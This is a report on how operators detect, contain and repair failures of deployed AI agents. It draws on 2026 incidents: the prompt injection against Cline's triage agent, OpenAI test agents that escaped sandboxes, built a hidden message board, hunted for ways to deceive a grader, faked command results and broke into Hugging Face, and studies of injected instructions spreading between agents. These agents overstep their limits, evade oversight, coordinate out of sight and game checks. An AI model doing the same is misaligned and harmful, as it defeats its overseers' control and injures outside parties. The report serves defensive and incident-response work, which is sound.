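# Monitoring and Containing Deployed AI Agents After a Failure Becomes Public

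## What it means to contain an agent's failure

An AI agent is a language model that takes several steps towards a goal using tools such as a command line, a web browser or an email account. Companies use agents to write software, submit expenses and handle payments. An agent is deployed when it does real work like this, for customers or inside a company. Sometimes an agent does something nobody asked for or authorised, and its operator, the organisation running it, stops it, changes something and restarts it. The failure is contained once the operator has stopped its immediate effects, even if the cause remains.

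Several such failures became public in 2026. Agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, between 11 and 13 July, by the dates in Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*. Anthropic then reviewed its own past tests and published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) on 30 July. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published an *Incident Report* on 4 August. By October, three US agencies (the standards institute NIST, the cybersecurity agency CISA and the National Security Agency) had drawn up ten voluntary practices for preparing for and responding to such incidents, as Townsend (2026) reported in *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents*.

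### One task from start to finish

Suppose a company sells a program that exports invoices, and a customer reports that the export fails whenever a client's name contains an accent. A developer passes the report to a coding agent. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes the loop that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, would then run, and he considers this loop central to every agent.

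The software around the model, called the harness, first assembles the prompt, a text containing standing instructions, a list of the available tools, a description of what the agent may access and, at the end, the developer's request. The harness sends the prompt to the model, which returns either a final answer or a request to use a tool, for instance to open the file with the export code. The harness, not the model, runs the command, adds the output to the end of the prompt and sends the longer text back. The model may then request further steps, such as running the export with an accented name, editing a line of code and running the tests again. The loop ends when the model returns a message instead of a tool request, such as a note that a correction is ready for review. One request from the developer can take hundreds of tool calls. A model can process only a limited amount of text at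 once, so in a long session Codex replaces the accumulated text with a shorter version.

To submit the correction, the agent needs permission to write to the company's code repository. It gets this from a credential, which is a password, key or token that gives its holder access to a system. Many agents also have a memory, made up of notes, instruction files and other saved material that the harness loads when a new session starts.

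Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) divides an agent into the model, the harness, the tools and the environment. A well-trained model can still do damage through a badly configured harness or a tool with too many permissions, and retraining the model would not fix either fault.

Now suppose the customer is a stranger with bad intentions, and the bug report contains an extra paragraph that tells any AI reading it to send a certain file to an outside address. The harness puts the report into the prompt with everything else. Codex labels each message with a role that indicates how much weight it should have, but the label only influences the model and doesn't block any action. If the agent sends the file, the stranger has carried out a prompt injection, in which an agent follows instructions hidden in material it reads as if its user had given them. *SoK* (Dehghantanha, 2026),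 a survey of attacks on agents, describes a similar case in which an attacker plants a command in a project's description file. It traces the failure to two design choices: the system trusted text it had fetched, and it let the model's output reach the command line unchecked.

Developers use the log, a stored record of what the agent read, decided and did, to find out what happened. A monitor is a rule, program or model that examines the agent's activity and raises an alert or blocks an action. Synchronous monitoring checks an outgoing message before it takes effect, while asynchronous monitoring checks it afterwards, when it is too late to stop a file from being sent. A sandbox is a restricted computing environment that limits which files, programs and networks the agent can reach, and an outbound network control is a rule that sets which outside addresses the sandbox can contact. In *How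 we contain Claude across products*, Anthropic argues for keeping credentials out of the sandbox, since an agent cannot leak credentials it cannot reach, even if injected text persuades it to try.

The sandbox in Codex, however, applies only to the command-line tool that OpenAI supplies. Bolin notes that other tools a user connects must enforce their own limits. An operator can therefore describe an agent as sandboxed when only some of its tools are.

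### Stopped, repaired, unlikely to return

Suppose the file contained the token for the code repository. The developer ends the session and cancels the token. This stops the harm, at least if the thief had no time to use the token.

The cause remains after the bug report is deleted, because anybody can file another with the same text. The theft was possible because the agent read strangers' messages while it had access to a valuable token and could freely send data out. The company removes the cause by changing that arrangement, for example by storing the token where the agent cannot read it. It also has to check the agent's memory. Anthropic warns that an injection saved in notes or instruction files loads again every time the agent starts, so ending the session may not have stopped the harm.

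Whether the failure will recur is a separate question. A failure recurs when it, or a variant with the same cause, happens again after a fix. A variant is a changed form of a known failure that gets past the fix for the original. To call recurrence unlikely, the company needs evidence that reworded injections also fail, that its other agents are not set up the same way, and that someone will notice if a colleague later puts the token back.

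These states can occur far apart in time. In AISI's incident, which arose in testing, the security team noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July, three days after the unsanctioned activity began. Within about an hour, staff had ended every run and isolated the machines. A week later, AISI was still building the finer network controls and live monitoring meant to address the causes.

*Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how OpenAI went through all three states with a model built to work alone for very long periods. During limited internal use, the model repeatedly worked around restrictions that earlier models had accepted, and OpenAI paused access to it. The company then turned the observed failures into new tests, trained the model to retain its instructions over long sessions, and added a monitor that follows a whole session and can pause it. Before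 restoring limited access, OpenAI replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged those they missed to be of low severity. This evidence is fairly thin, because OpenAI gives no counts and concedes that a replay does not always lead the model to attempt the same act, so a replay without misbehavior may reflect luck. Better support for the decision is that the monitor stayed on after access was restored, and there was no serious circumvention in the first several weeks.

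A failure can also become rarer without anyone finding its cause. Anthropic built a simulation of the worst incident from its own tests. Claude Mythos 5, the model involved, took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, and two newer models did so in roughly 30%. Anthropic could not identify a single root cause for the biased reasoning behind the original incident, though it suspects that changes in training explain the improvement. A repair can also introduce a new fault. OpenAI disclosed in November that an agent had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, but had not run them. The company suspects that training against prompt injection played a part.

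Outsiders can seldom tell which state an operator has reached. The company Manifold Security had recorded 59 public incidents in its ledger by 30 October. IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* reports that operators had fully disclosed the root cause in only 24% of them.

### Who may learn of a failure

One of OpenAI's incidents shows why stopping an agent may not be enough. During an internal evaluation, the long-running model posted its work to a public contest for training a small language model quickly, although its instructions were to report only on an internal channel. OpenAI soon withdrew the submission, but other entrants, including an agent running Anthropic's Opus 4.7, had already built on its method. That method was harmless, but a method for bypassing a safeguard could spread the same way.

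Attackers can read about a weakness and look for other products that share it. Other running agents can come across what an agent leaves behind. In AISI's tests, later agents found and reused accounts that an earlier one had created. Later models may absorb published reports of the failure through their training data, or show the same tendency because their developer trained them in a similar way.

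When an agent's failure becomes public, operators of similar products can use what they learn to protect themselves. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler points out that Anthropic began its review of 141,006 test runs after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. Several US banks have since restricted the credentials and systems their agents can use, according to unnamed sources in Business Standard's *US banks tighten AI-agent controls after models bypass safety safeguards* (2026), although no bank had suffered such an incident.

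A public warning to operators also reaches attackers. The usual compromise is coordinated disclosure, in which the finder of a weakness first tells whoever can fix it, and the two agree on a date to make it public.

### When a single fix is enough

A one-time fix is a change made in response to a failure, with no continuing check that it still works. The first fix failed after both the incident involving Cline, a coding agent, and the one at Hugging Face. The central question is when such a fix is enough and when an operator needs safeguards that keep running.

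How long a fix lasts depends largely on where the cause lies. Claude Code, Anthropic's commercial coding agent, used to read a project's settings before asking whether the user trusted the project, so a stranger's settings could run commands before the user agreed. Anthropic changed Claude Code to ask first. Because the fault was in ordinary software, the fix should hold until somebody rewrites that code. But Anthropic received three reports of faults with this structure between mid-2025 and January 2026, which suggests that a lasting repair has to cover every step that runs before the user consents.

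A model's susceptibility to injected instructions is harder to settle permanently. Anthropic reports that, on a benchmark from the security company Gray Swan, attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time on a single attempt and 5–6% after 100 attempts that adapted to the model's responses. The second figure matters more when an attacker can keep trying. Anthropic concludes that defences in the model will never be fully effective, which is a reason to put limits on the environment and to keep monitoring the agent.

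Some fixes fall between these cases because they were sound when made but later became outdated. AISI had judged open internet access an acceptable risk in tests of earlier models, and it admits that it did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as capabilities advanced. More capable models made the same network settings unsafe. Verma (2026), in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, argues that laboratories locked systems down quickly after the summer's incidents, but their ability to detect a loss of control fell behind. If she is right, an operator may not discover that an old fix no longer works until the failure recurs.

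### Testing, internal use and commercial deployment

In testing, an evaluator measures an agent by giving it a task. In internal use, an organisation's staff give the agent real work, sometimes with a model that outsiders cannot buy. In commercial deployment, customers run the agent on their own files and accounts, with the safeguards that ship with the product.

The best-documented failures of summer 2026 come from tests. A legal commentary on Mondaq compares the disclosures by OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI. It finds that none of the incidents occurred in ordinary commercial deployment and warns against treating them as one problem. At OpenAI, agents got out of a closed environment through a software vulnerability. Anthropic's models had internet access because of a misconfiguration, while AISI had granted it on purpose. Anthropic confirms in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026)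 that in both of the latter cases its models were intentionally run without their usual cyber safeguards. Evaluators remove these safeguards to measure the most a model can do.

Such tests reveal little about how often agents take unsanctioned actions. In 122 runs across seven models, AISI found 19 unsanctioned actions, spread over 10 runs (about 8%). Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and most belonged to one sustained effort by a single agent. The task was hard, and in some runs a faulty prompt made it look impossible to complete within the rules. AISI says it cannot yet tell how likely the behaviour is elsewhere. The tests do establish that an agent pursuing a difficult task can set out to deceive real people without being told to, and an operator can plan for that without knowing how often it happens.

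According to Anthropic's own later analysis, the filters that detect and block cyberattacks in one of its released models would have stopped all three of its main incidents, and the checks on autonomous actions in its coding product would have stopped two. These results are somewhat reassuring about commercial use, but they come from the developer and concern incidents it already knew about.

Tests can also miss failures. OpenAI's evaluations missed the failures that surfaced once its staff used the long-running model, and Anthropic's pre-release checks did not reveal misalignment as severe as Mythos 5's. Anthropic says it is still an open research problem to build evaluations that represent behaviour in deployment. Nobody was attacking the agents in these laboratory incidents, but a deployed agent also reads messages from strangers who may want to misuse it.

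The US agencies' guidance is aimed mainly at organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents, though it "may also apply" to those that deploy them. The co-founder of Mitiga, a security company, objects in TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* that the guidance's definition of an incident excludes actions caused by prompt injection. If so, the theft of the invoice company's token would not count as an incident.

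## Two cases in which the first fix failed

Cline and OpenAI each found in 2026 that an AI agent had exposed a serious weakness, and each made a quick repair and resumed work. Cline's repair failed after eight days and OpenAI's after two. Cline's agent was deployed and read bug reports from the public. OpenAI's agents were in training or under test, without the safeguards its customers get.

### Cline and the wrong token

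Cline is an open-source coding agent that runs in a developer's editor or from the command line. Its makers work in public on the code-hosting site GitHub, where anyone can file a bug report. On 21 December 2025 they added an automated process that passed every new report to Claude for a first response. *Post-mortem* (Rizwan, 2026), the company's own account, explains that this process was flawed because any GitHub user could trigger the Claude agent, and the agent could run commands on the machine that hosted it.

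The agent could read Cline's code and reply to reports, but it could not change the code. However, it shared temporary storage with the process that published a test version of Cline every night, which held the tokens needed to publish it. An attacker could use a prompt injection to make the agent leave altered files in that storage. The nightly process would then load the files and expose its tokens to the attacker. Adnan Khan (2026), the security researcher who found the weakness, points out in *Clinejection* that a token for test versions could also publish the version that customers install.

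Khan reported the problem on 1 January 2026, through GitHub's private channel and by email. He tried again on 8 January, 18 January and 7 February, and received only a ticket number. On 9 February he published his findings. Within 30 minutes Cline had removed the agent and begun replacing its tokens.

Cline correctly replaced the tokens for two editor marketplaces. The third token was for npm, the public registry from which developers install Cline's command-line version, but staff deleted the wrong one. They checked npm's management page, which showed no active tokens, but that page did not list the exposed token.

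The next day, somebody wrote to Khan anonymously, claiming to hold Cline tokens that still worked, and Khan passed the message on. On 11 February Cline replied that it had replaced every publishing token, audited its past releases and found no unauthorised ones. Although the audit could show that nobody had yet misused a token, it could not rule out that a thief still had one.

At 3:26 a.m. Pacific time on 17 February, an unknown person used the old npm token to publish a new version of Cline. The program itself was unchanged, but installing it also installed OpenClaw, a legitimate open-source agent that developers had not asked for. The security company StepSecurity detected the suspicious release 14 minutes later, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680*. Cline published a clean version at 11:23 a.m. and then marked the altered one as not to be used, about eight hours after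 it appeared.

StepSecurity put the number of downloads in that time at roughly 4,000 (The Hacker News, 2026). An Endor Labs researcher quoted in the same article considered the impact low because OpenClaw is not malicious and the installation did not start its background service. Cline's editor extensions were unaffected. The harm stayed small mainly because the intruder chose to publish software that was not malicious. The intruder could have used the same token to deliver malicious software to everyone who installed that version.

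### Dating the theft

Cline removed the vulnerable agent within half an hour of Khan disclosing the flaw. The intruder on 17 February, eight days after the disclosure, used a token that someone had already stolen. Snyk's *How “Clinejection” Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026), like many other accounts, instead describes the intrusion as somebody exploiting the flaw after Khan disclosed it.

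Public records suggest that the theft came before Khan's post. Michael Bargury used an AI tool to search archives of GitHub activity and recovered a deleted bug report containing a prompt injection (*Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, 2026). An account with a name resembling one of GitHub's own had filed it with Cline on 28 January, 12 days before the post. The account opened and closed further test reports until 31 January.

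Meanwhile, Khan had been watching Cline's public build records. Between 31 January and 3 February he saw unusual failures in the nightly publishing processes, including the one for npm. The failures showed a sign of a tool he had released to demonstrate this kind of attack. That sign appears when the tool's changes go wrong, so the failures are better evidence of tampering than of a successful theft. The anonymous message of 10 February is evidence that a theft succeeded, because its sender claimed to have a working npm token and somebody used one a week later.

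A reader of Khan's post would have had to plant files within half an hour and then wait for a nightly build to load them, but Cline cut its publishing processes off from the shared storage that same day. The theft therefore most likely happened between 28 January and 9 February, and probably by 3 February. Bargury dates the compromise to the bug report of 28 January, although the thief would still have needed at least one nightly build after that. Cline has given no date, and SafeDep's *AI Agent Cline v2.3.0 Compromised* notes that nobody has publicly confirmed the exact method. The claim that the owner of the January account published the altered version is also an inference.

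The January attack came before the post was published, so the attacker cannot have learned of the weakness from it. Khan had tested his idea only on a copy of Cline's code, but the copy was public, and from 2 January anyone could read his trial injections there. Bargury thinks the attacker found them by following Khan's activity on GitHub. The injection of 28 January repeated a made-up software name from Khan's trials, which makes an independent discovery unlikely.

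### OpenAI's agents before the repair

In its technical report on the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI traces the events to training runs in the spring. Its agents worked in sandboxes that were supposed to restrict or block internet access. They fetched software packages from OpenAI's internal installation of Artifactory, a package server made by JFrog. Many agents used the same server with the same credential.

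On 8 May OpenAI unintentionally gave an agent an impossible task, which depended on files the agent could not reach. The agent kept trying and attempted to make the package server fetch the files from outside. The attempt failed but left a file on the server. On 12 May another agent was missing a file and reasoned that an agent elsewhere might have it, so it left a note on the server asking for it. Other agents found notes like this and added their own, turning the server into an improvised message board. They needed only the credential OpenAI had given them to write on it.

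By 26 May, agents had reached the internet through a flaw in the server, partly by using information from the board. Around this time, an OpenAI team noticed both an agent's use of the board and some forbidden internet access. Agents were still using the board in June.

The next stage took place in ExploitGym, an 898-task test of hacking ability. In each task, an agent must attack a program through one specified vulnerability and retrieve a secret string, called a flag, as proof. On 26 June, agents taking this test found another flaw in the package server and made themselves its administrators.

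The next day, a security tool raised an alert because something was scanning OpenAI's research network. Responders traced the activity to ExploitGym. They saw that the agents were using the package server to exchange messages and to get further into the network, but the on-call staff advised that the run didn't need to be stopped.

The agents went on for another week. They installed their own add-ons on the server and exchanged commands and credentials. Late on 4 July, they generated so much traffic that the server went down. Responders discovered only while restoring the server on 5 July that agents had set up an administrator account.

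OpenAI took the server offline and had a new one running by 01:16 UTC on 6 July. It removed the shared credential from new runs, blocked the functions the agents had exploited and restricted the requests they could make. It also reported the vulnerability to JFrog. Around midday the new server rejected three attempts to reach outside addresses, so the repair had some effect. Testing resumed on 7 July. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response still did not know about the message board or see why it mattered, even though responders had identified it on 27 June.

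### The break-in at Hugging Face

At 00:06 UTC on 8 July, about 47 hours after the new server came online, agents used it to reach a public bug-tracking site. OpenAI attributes the escape to a separate, previously unknown vulnerability in the server.

The message board returned the same day. An agent found that it could create folders on the server, and a few hours later it used a folder's name to ask for help with its task. Three hours after that first message, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages.

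On 10 July an agent found 14 Hugging Face credentials that their owners had exposed on the internet, and posted them to the board. The next day agents used exposed credentials and flaws in Hugging Face's systems to start running commands there. In under 13 hours they went from one compromised machine to administrator-level access in several parts of the company's infrastructure. By 13 July they had run code on 41 production workers (the processes that handle users' datasets) and copied four private code repositories.

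Hugging Face shut the agents out on 13 July without knowing whose they were. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, describes an intrusion by an autonomous AI system. The intruder reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, but the company found no sign of tampering with public models. According to Elastic, a security software company, Hugging Face staff later reconstructed more than 17,000 actions by the intruder.

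OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a worried customer to ask whether the intruder had accessed OpenAI's data. Two days later, OpenAI's own security tool flagged agents misusing internal accounts, and responders began stopping the tests about five and a half hours after that. They found Hugging Face credentials in files that the agents had stored with an outside service. On 20 July, Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials because of the break-in. OpenAI announced its agents' involvement on 21 July.

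### METR's investigation

METR, which evaluates AI models, sent two staff to OpenAI with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. The three spent six days there over three visits and described what they learned in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). OpenAI gave them more than 70,000 messages and files from the main board and about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and written reasoning.

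They estimate that about 1,200 agents used the board and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Both figures cover the main board from 8 to 13 July and exclude the boards from May and June. About 95% of the agents ran an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent. The rest ran GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells, with the cyber filters switched off.

Many agents had tasks that nobody could complete. No model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, by OpenAI's count, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Within hours the agents had worked out how the test generated its flags. They could have submitted one and received full marks, because OpenAI did not check how they obtained it. But they had read the test's published description and expected a grader to check this, so they spent the following days looking for ways to deceive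 that grader.

Accounts of why the agents attacked Hugging Face differ. Hugging Face's staff, whom Schneier (2026) quotes in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, believe the agents were looking for the test's solutions, and OpenAI also describes a search for answers online. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the grader worked. Their conclusion has better support than Hugging Face's because they could examine the agents' reasoning, while Hugging Face had to infer the motive from outside. If Wijk and colleagues are right, removing leaked solutions from the internet would not have been enough, because agents would still have had a reason to break into any system that might hold clues about the grader.

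The investigators had far more material than three people could read, so they gave most of the analysis to AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack. One of these assistants overlooked a large amount of data when it prepared a chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two datasets. The assistants also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents they were studying, and the investigators worry that this made deceptive behaviour look more innocent. The investigators saw no sign that the assistants were lying, but doubt that they would have noticed.

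The records also had flaws. In at least 7% of the transcripts, agents faked the results of some of their own commands. The investigators found only small, obvious experiments in faking, but they may have missed more skilful ones. OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, a day after agents gained administrator rights over the systems running the server. The investigators think it unlikely that agents altered the messages, but they cannot rule it out.

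They tested whether their collection was complete by picking 100 messages at random and looking for the agent that had written each one. They concluded that the agents in their transcripts had produced well over 95% of the relevant messages. The headline counts are therefore more reliable than the accounts of what particular agents were trying to do.

The investigators wrote little about why the repair failed. They had agreed with OpenAI to leave out the company's response, its planned repairs and how the behaviour arose in training. They had to take OpenAI's word that the new server started without the old messages. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free computing from OpenAI. The company could also remove confidential information from their text. Nearly everything public about the repair comes from OpenAI.

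### What the July repair left in place

OpenAI had blocked the flaw that gave agents administrator rights in June, but the server had others, and agents needed only one more. Willison (2026) noticed that JFrog's notes for a later release credit OpenAI with finding eight vulnerabilities. OpenAI may have already blocked some of these, or found some only when it searched after the incident, so the total doesn't show how many were still open on 6 July.

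The new message board did not depend on a vulnerability. The minimal permissions agents needed to install packages also let them create folders, and Artifactory was not designed to hide users' activity from one another. The new server had the same design, so agents could find one another again.

Replacing the server also did not change the models. The research model had been in training during the weeks when agents were using the earlier board and reaching the internet through the server. OpenAI later examined one of its training runs and found that the model had more and more often probed its surroundings beyond the limits of its tasks. The overall rate of unauthorised communication between agents stayed about level, but serious cases, such as passing on data that other agents were not meant to have, rose sharply.

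Training had rewarded some of this behaviour. In one task, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. The agent found a way to access the original, copied it and was rewarded for a correct answer, which made similar shortcuts more likely.

These habits and the impossible tasks in the test probably both contributed, and neither cause was in the server. It is hard to say how much the habits mattered. The agent that started the main July board did not know of an earlier one, as one would expect if the tendency lay in the model. But the repair had left the impossible tasks in the test, which gave agents a strong reason to look for another way. OpenAI found that agents were more likely to join the board when their task was harder and when they had longer to work on it.

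OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* acknowledges that the company first saw the break-in mainly as a security problem. It concluded only later that its models had resorted to forbidden methods because their tasks were hard. The early July repairs fit the first view, since they all changed the server or access to it.

Stolen keys caused a further failure. On 19 July, agents running a different internal model searched the server's storage and found key material and code for forging administrator credentials. Earlier agents had left these where anyone on the server could read them. The new agents used them to become administrators again. They then read 956 secrets from OpenAI's cloud storage for credentials and may have exposed a small part of its research systems to the internet.

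This model came from the same family as Astra, OpenAI's next model, but had different later training. It did not need to have learned how to steal the keys, because other agents had already stolen them. Those agents had probably left the material there after stealing the server's signing key on 13 July, a week after the repair. A more thorough clean-up on 6 July could not have removed it, but keeping each run's files separate on the server would have stopped later agents from finding it.

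### What a better repair would have prevented

| | Cline | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Setting | Deployed agent, open to the public | Agents in training and testing |
| Warning before the fix | Khan's report, 1 January | Security alert, 27 June |
| First fix | 9 February, 39 days later | 5–6 July, about eight days later |
| What the fix missed | A stolen token that still worked | Other flaws in the server, and the agents' reasons for seeking a way out |
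| Failure after the fix | 17 February, eight days later | 8 July, about 47 hours after the new server came online |

The two repairs failed in opposite ways. Cline removed the cause by taking down the triage agent, so no one could inject instructions into it again. But it had not contained the harm, because the thief still had a key. OpenAI stopped the immediate harm by taking the compromised server offline, but then ran similar agents on the same test with the same kind of server. The failure recurred on 8 July through a variant of the original escape.

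On 9 February, Cline could have prevented the altered release by cancelling one more token and [confirming that it no longer worked], assuming the thief had no others. That repair would still have come too late to prevent the theft. If the thief had the token by 3 February, Cline's customers were exposed for at least six days before the company did anything, protected only by luck or the thief's restraint. Cline could have avoided the whole incident by removing the agent in the 27 days between Khan's first report and the first known attack.

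It is less clear what a better repair could have achieved at OpenAI. The company removed the package server from this research environment after 20 July. Had it done so on 5 July, the agents could not have taken the route they used to reach Hugging Face. But agents had also found other routes. In May, agents in an unrelated training run used a separate service, meant for supervised web access, to write to Hugging Face with exposed credentials. On 9 July, two agents broke out of their sandboxes into the host machines. Removing the server earlier would probably have prevented this break-in but not made another escape attempt any less likely.

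OpenAI would have had a better chance if it had stopped the run on 27 June and asked why its agents were behaving this way before starting another. It also claims that the system it now uses to monitor agents' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That is plausible, given how openly the agents discussed their plans, but OpenAI had expanded the system after the incident and already knew what to look for when it made this assessment.

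The risk to OpenAI's customers is harder to judge from these events. In preliminary experiments on the same test, OpenAI found that agents' tendency to attack systems outside their task could fall by more than 99% when they ran with the instructions and software of its commercial coding product. No outside group has confirmed that figure. Cline's case is direct evidence of the risk in ordinary use, because it involved a commercially available model and an agent doing the job its operator had given it.

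## How knowledge of a failure spreads

Knowledge of a failure reaches attackers, operators of similar products, running agents and later models in different ways and at different speeds, and it can spread without a published report. Whoever stole Cline's token had probably learned of the weakness from a researcher's public test copy, and OpenAI's agents regained control of the package server with keys that earlier agents had left there.

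### Attackers

To attack ordinary software, someone has to know where the flaw is and how to trigger it. A public description reveals where it is, and the fix often reveals how to trigger it, because anyone can compare the old code with the new. Exploiting an agent's weakness can take less skill. Prompt injections are written in ordinary language, so an attacker may only need to know that a product reads strangers' messages while holding a valuable credential.

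The most systematic data on timing concern conventional software in real use. VulnCheck, a company that tracks attacks, keeps a list of flaws that it has evidence were exploited. *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) reports 495 additions to the list in the first half of 2026. The median time from a flaw's publication in CVE, the public catalogue of software flaws, to evidence of an attack was 80 days, down from 120 in 2025. In 23.4% of cases, the attack came on or before the day of publication. That share was 28.9% in 2025, but the previous edition, *State of Exploitation 2026* (Garrity, 2026), reports 23.6% for 2024, so the 2025 figure may have been a temporary rise.

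Other counts give much shorter times. Rapid7's *2026 Global Threat Landscape Report* says the median time between a flaw's publication and its appearance on CISA's list of exploited flaws fell from 8.5 days to 5. Google Cloud's *M-Trends 2026* estimates the mean time to exploit at minus seven days, meaning that attacks began on average a week before a patch existed. The mean was 63 days in 2018 and minus one in 2024, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*.

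These figures are compatible. Google Cloud counts from the patch, so its mean drops below zero when enough attacks come before the patch. VulnCheck also adds old flaws when evidence of an attack turns up, which lengthens its median. The most useful figure for an operator is probably the number of flaws attackers used within 31 days of publication. Garrity puts it at roughly 200 for the first half of 2026, close to his counts for 2025 (194) and 2024 (196). A minority of flaws therefore leave almost no time to react, but early attacks have not become more common.

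Few of these flaws involve AI. Garrity lists 28 in AI products, which include agents and tools for building them. Intruders who attacked one such tool, Langflow, collected credentials, probably for services such as OpenAI and Claude, and tried to move further into the network.

A published description of a vulnerability used to help AI attackers a great deal. In 2024, Fang, Bindu, Gupta and Kang ran a GPT-4 agent against 15 known vulnerabilities in a test environment (*LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities*). The agent exploited 87% of them when given the CVE description and 7% without it. The sample was small and the model is now several generations old. By 2026, models had solved most of the tasks in ExploitGym, where each task specifies the vulnerability.

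Newer models also find many flaws without a description. Anthropic claimed 23,019 findings by Claude in Project Glasswing, its effort to discover vulnerabilities with AI, but Garrity could match only 126 of them to published CVE entries. The advantage of reading a description has probably shrunk since 2024, but measuring by how much would require repeating the comparison with current models.

### How many installations a patch leaves exposed

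A patch protects only those who install it. Suppose 10,000 companies run an agent with the same flaw, the agent's maker releases a patch on the day the flaw becomes public, and the number of companies without the patch halves every 14 days. After *t* days, 10,000 × 2^(−*t*/14) companies remain exposed. The table compares this with the number exposed if companies patch twice as fast.

| Days after publication | Exposed, halving every 14 days | Exposed, halving every 7 days |
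|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 3 | about 8,600 | about 7,400 |
| 14 | 5,000 | 2,500 |
| 31 | about 2,200 | about 460 |
| 80 | about 190 | about 4 |

The numbers are invented, but they show why the median of 80 days is not reassuring. An attacker who waits that long finds few unpatched systems, while one who acts on the third day finds most systems still unpatched, even if everyone patches twice as fast. A recent CISA directive, which Garrity cites, sets deadlines as short as three days for patching especially dangerous flaws, such as those attackers are already using. Companies that cannot meet such a deadline need another way to reduce the danger, such as switching off the affected feature until they have patched it.

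The example also depends on each company having to act for itself. A vendor that hosts an agent can repair it for every customer at once, but customers who have written the unsafe configuration into their own projects must each find and change it. A patch also doesn't revoke credentials that an attacker has already stolen, as Cline discovered.

### Operators of similar products

If two companies connect an agent to their systems in the same way, they have the same weakness, so a failure at one can also occur at the other without any information passing between them. A warning about the failure, however, has to be passed from one company to the other.

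In late 2025 the security company Aikido publicised a weakness of this kind, which it named PromptPwnd. It affects automated workflows on GitHub and the similar service GitLab. A workflow is a set of instructions that runs when something happens in a project, such as when someone files a bug report. Daelman's *PromptPwnd* explains that the unsafe workflows put text from strangers into an agent's prompt and also gave the agent tools and a powerful token. A prompt injection could therefore make the agent publish the token.

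Aikido demonstrated this without real credentials on a private copy of the repository for Gemini CLI, Google's command-line agent. Google fixed its workflow within four days of the report. Workflows that used Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex or GitHub's AI Inference could have the same weakness. By default, Claude Code and Codex ran only for people with permission to change the project, so their workflows could be vulnerable only if an operator had switched off that protection and, for Codex, weakened another setting.

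Daelman says at least five Fortune 500 companies were affected but doesn't name them, and Aikido sells a scanner for the problem. According to CyberScoop, he thinks the flaw is rooted in the architecture of most AI models. A model's tendency to follow injected text does come from its architecture, and an operator can't fix it. But the operator can decide whether strangers may start the agent and which access tokens it holds.

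*Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) has since measured how common the weakness is. The researchers collected 13,392 public workflows that use AI components and wrote a program to trace whether outsiders' text could reach an agent or a later script. The program flagged 519 workflows. The researchers reviewed each by hand and judged 496 exploitable. Other people had already reported 153 of the 496, but the owners had not fixed them.

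The exploitable workflows varied widely in how much harm they allowed. In some, an attacker could do little more than attach a wrong label to a bug report, while in about 62% the attacker could influence commands or tools. In most of the 496, the danger came from a later script that trusted the model's answer, which an operator would miss by watching only the agent's own tool calls.

Warning one operator did not remove the weakness everywhere, even within the same company. After Google had repaired its Gemini CLI workflow, Wang and colleagues reported that an official example workflow for the same agent also let outsiders' text through. Google has fixed the example too, but anyone who copied it earlier would have to correct their own copy. OpenAI acknowledged a similar weakness in a workflow that labels bug reports for Codex.

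Protection works best when it is built into the AI component that workflows share. Wang and colleagues found 881 workflows in which outsiders' text would have reached an agent or script without a check to stop it. An effective check stopped it in 362 of them. The shared component supplied the check in 335 of these, and the workflow's owner had added one in only 56 (some had both). A safe default from the component's developer can therefore protect operators who have never heard of the problem. But only 21 of the 1,033 AI components the researchers examined offered explicit control over who could start them.

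Wang and colleagues analysed the workflows without attacking them, so some may be harder to exploit in practice. *GitInject* (2026) partly fills this gap by testing 11 attack scenarios on real GitHub workflows in isolated repositories, using agents from four AI providers. Each provider's agent was susceptible to at least one attack. The most serious attacks depended on how a standard GitHub component stores credentials, so an operator could be exposed without having written any unusual code.

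Workflows in actual projects provide strong evidence that this weakness is widespread, but there is much less evidence of harm. An attacker exploited Cline's triage agent, which had the same basic design, but Aikido, Wang and colleagues, and *GitInject* found weaknesses rather than victims.

### Agents already running

An agent can pass on a failure without understanding it. It only has to take an instruction from a message, file or web page, save it somewhere the agent will read again, and repeat it to another agent.

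*Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) tested whether instructions could spread this way through conversation alone. Pairs of agents exchanged messages in a test environment. The software then wiped their conversation, so an instruction survived only if an agent had saved it in a file. Newly infected agents then talked to uninfected ones. The instructions were for unwanted actions, ranging from leaving an advertisement in a text file to deleting the user's files. An automated search had refined the wording of the instructions over several generations, keeping the versions that spread best.

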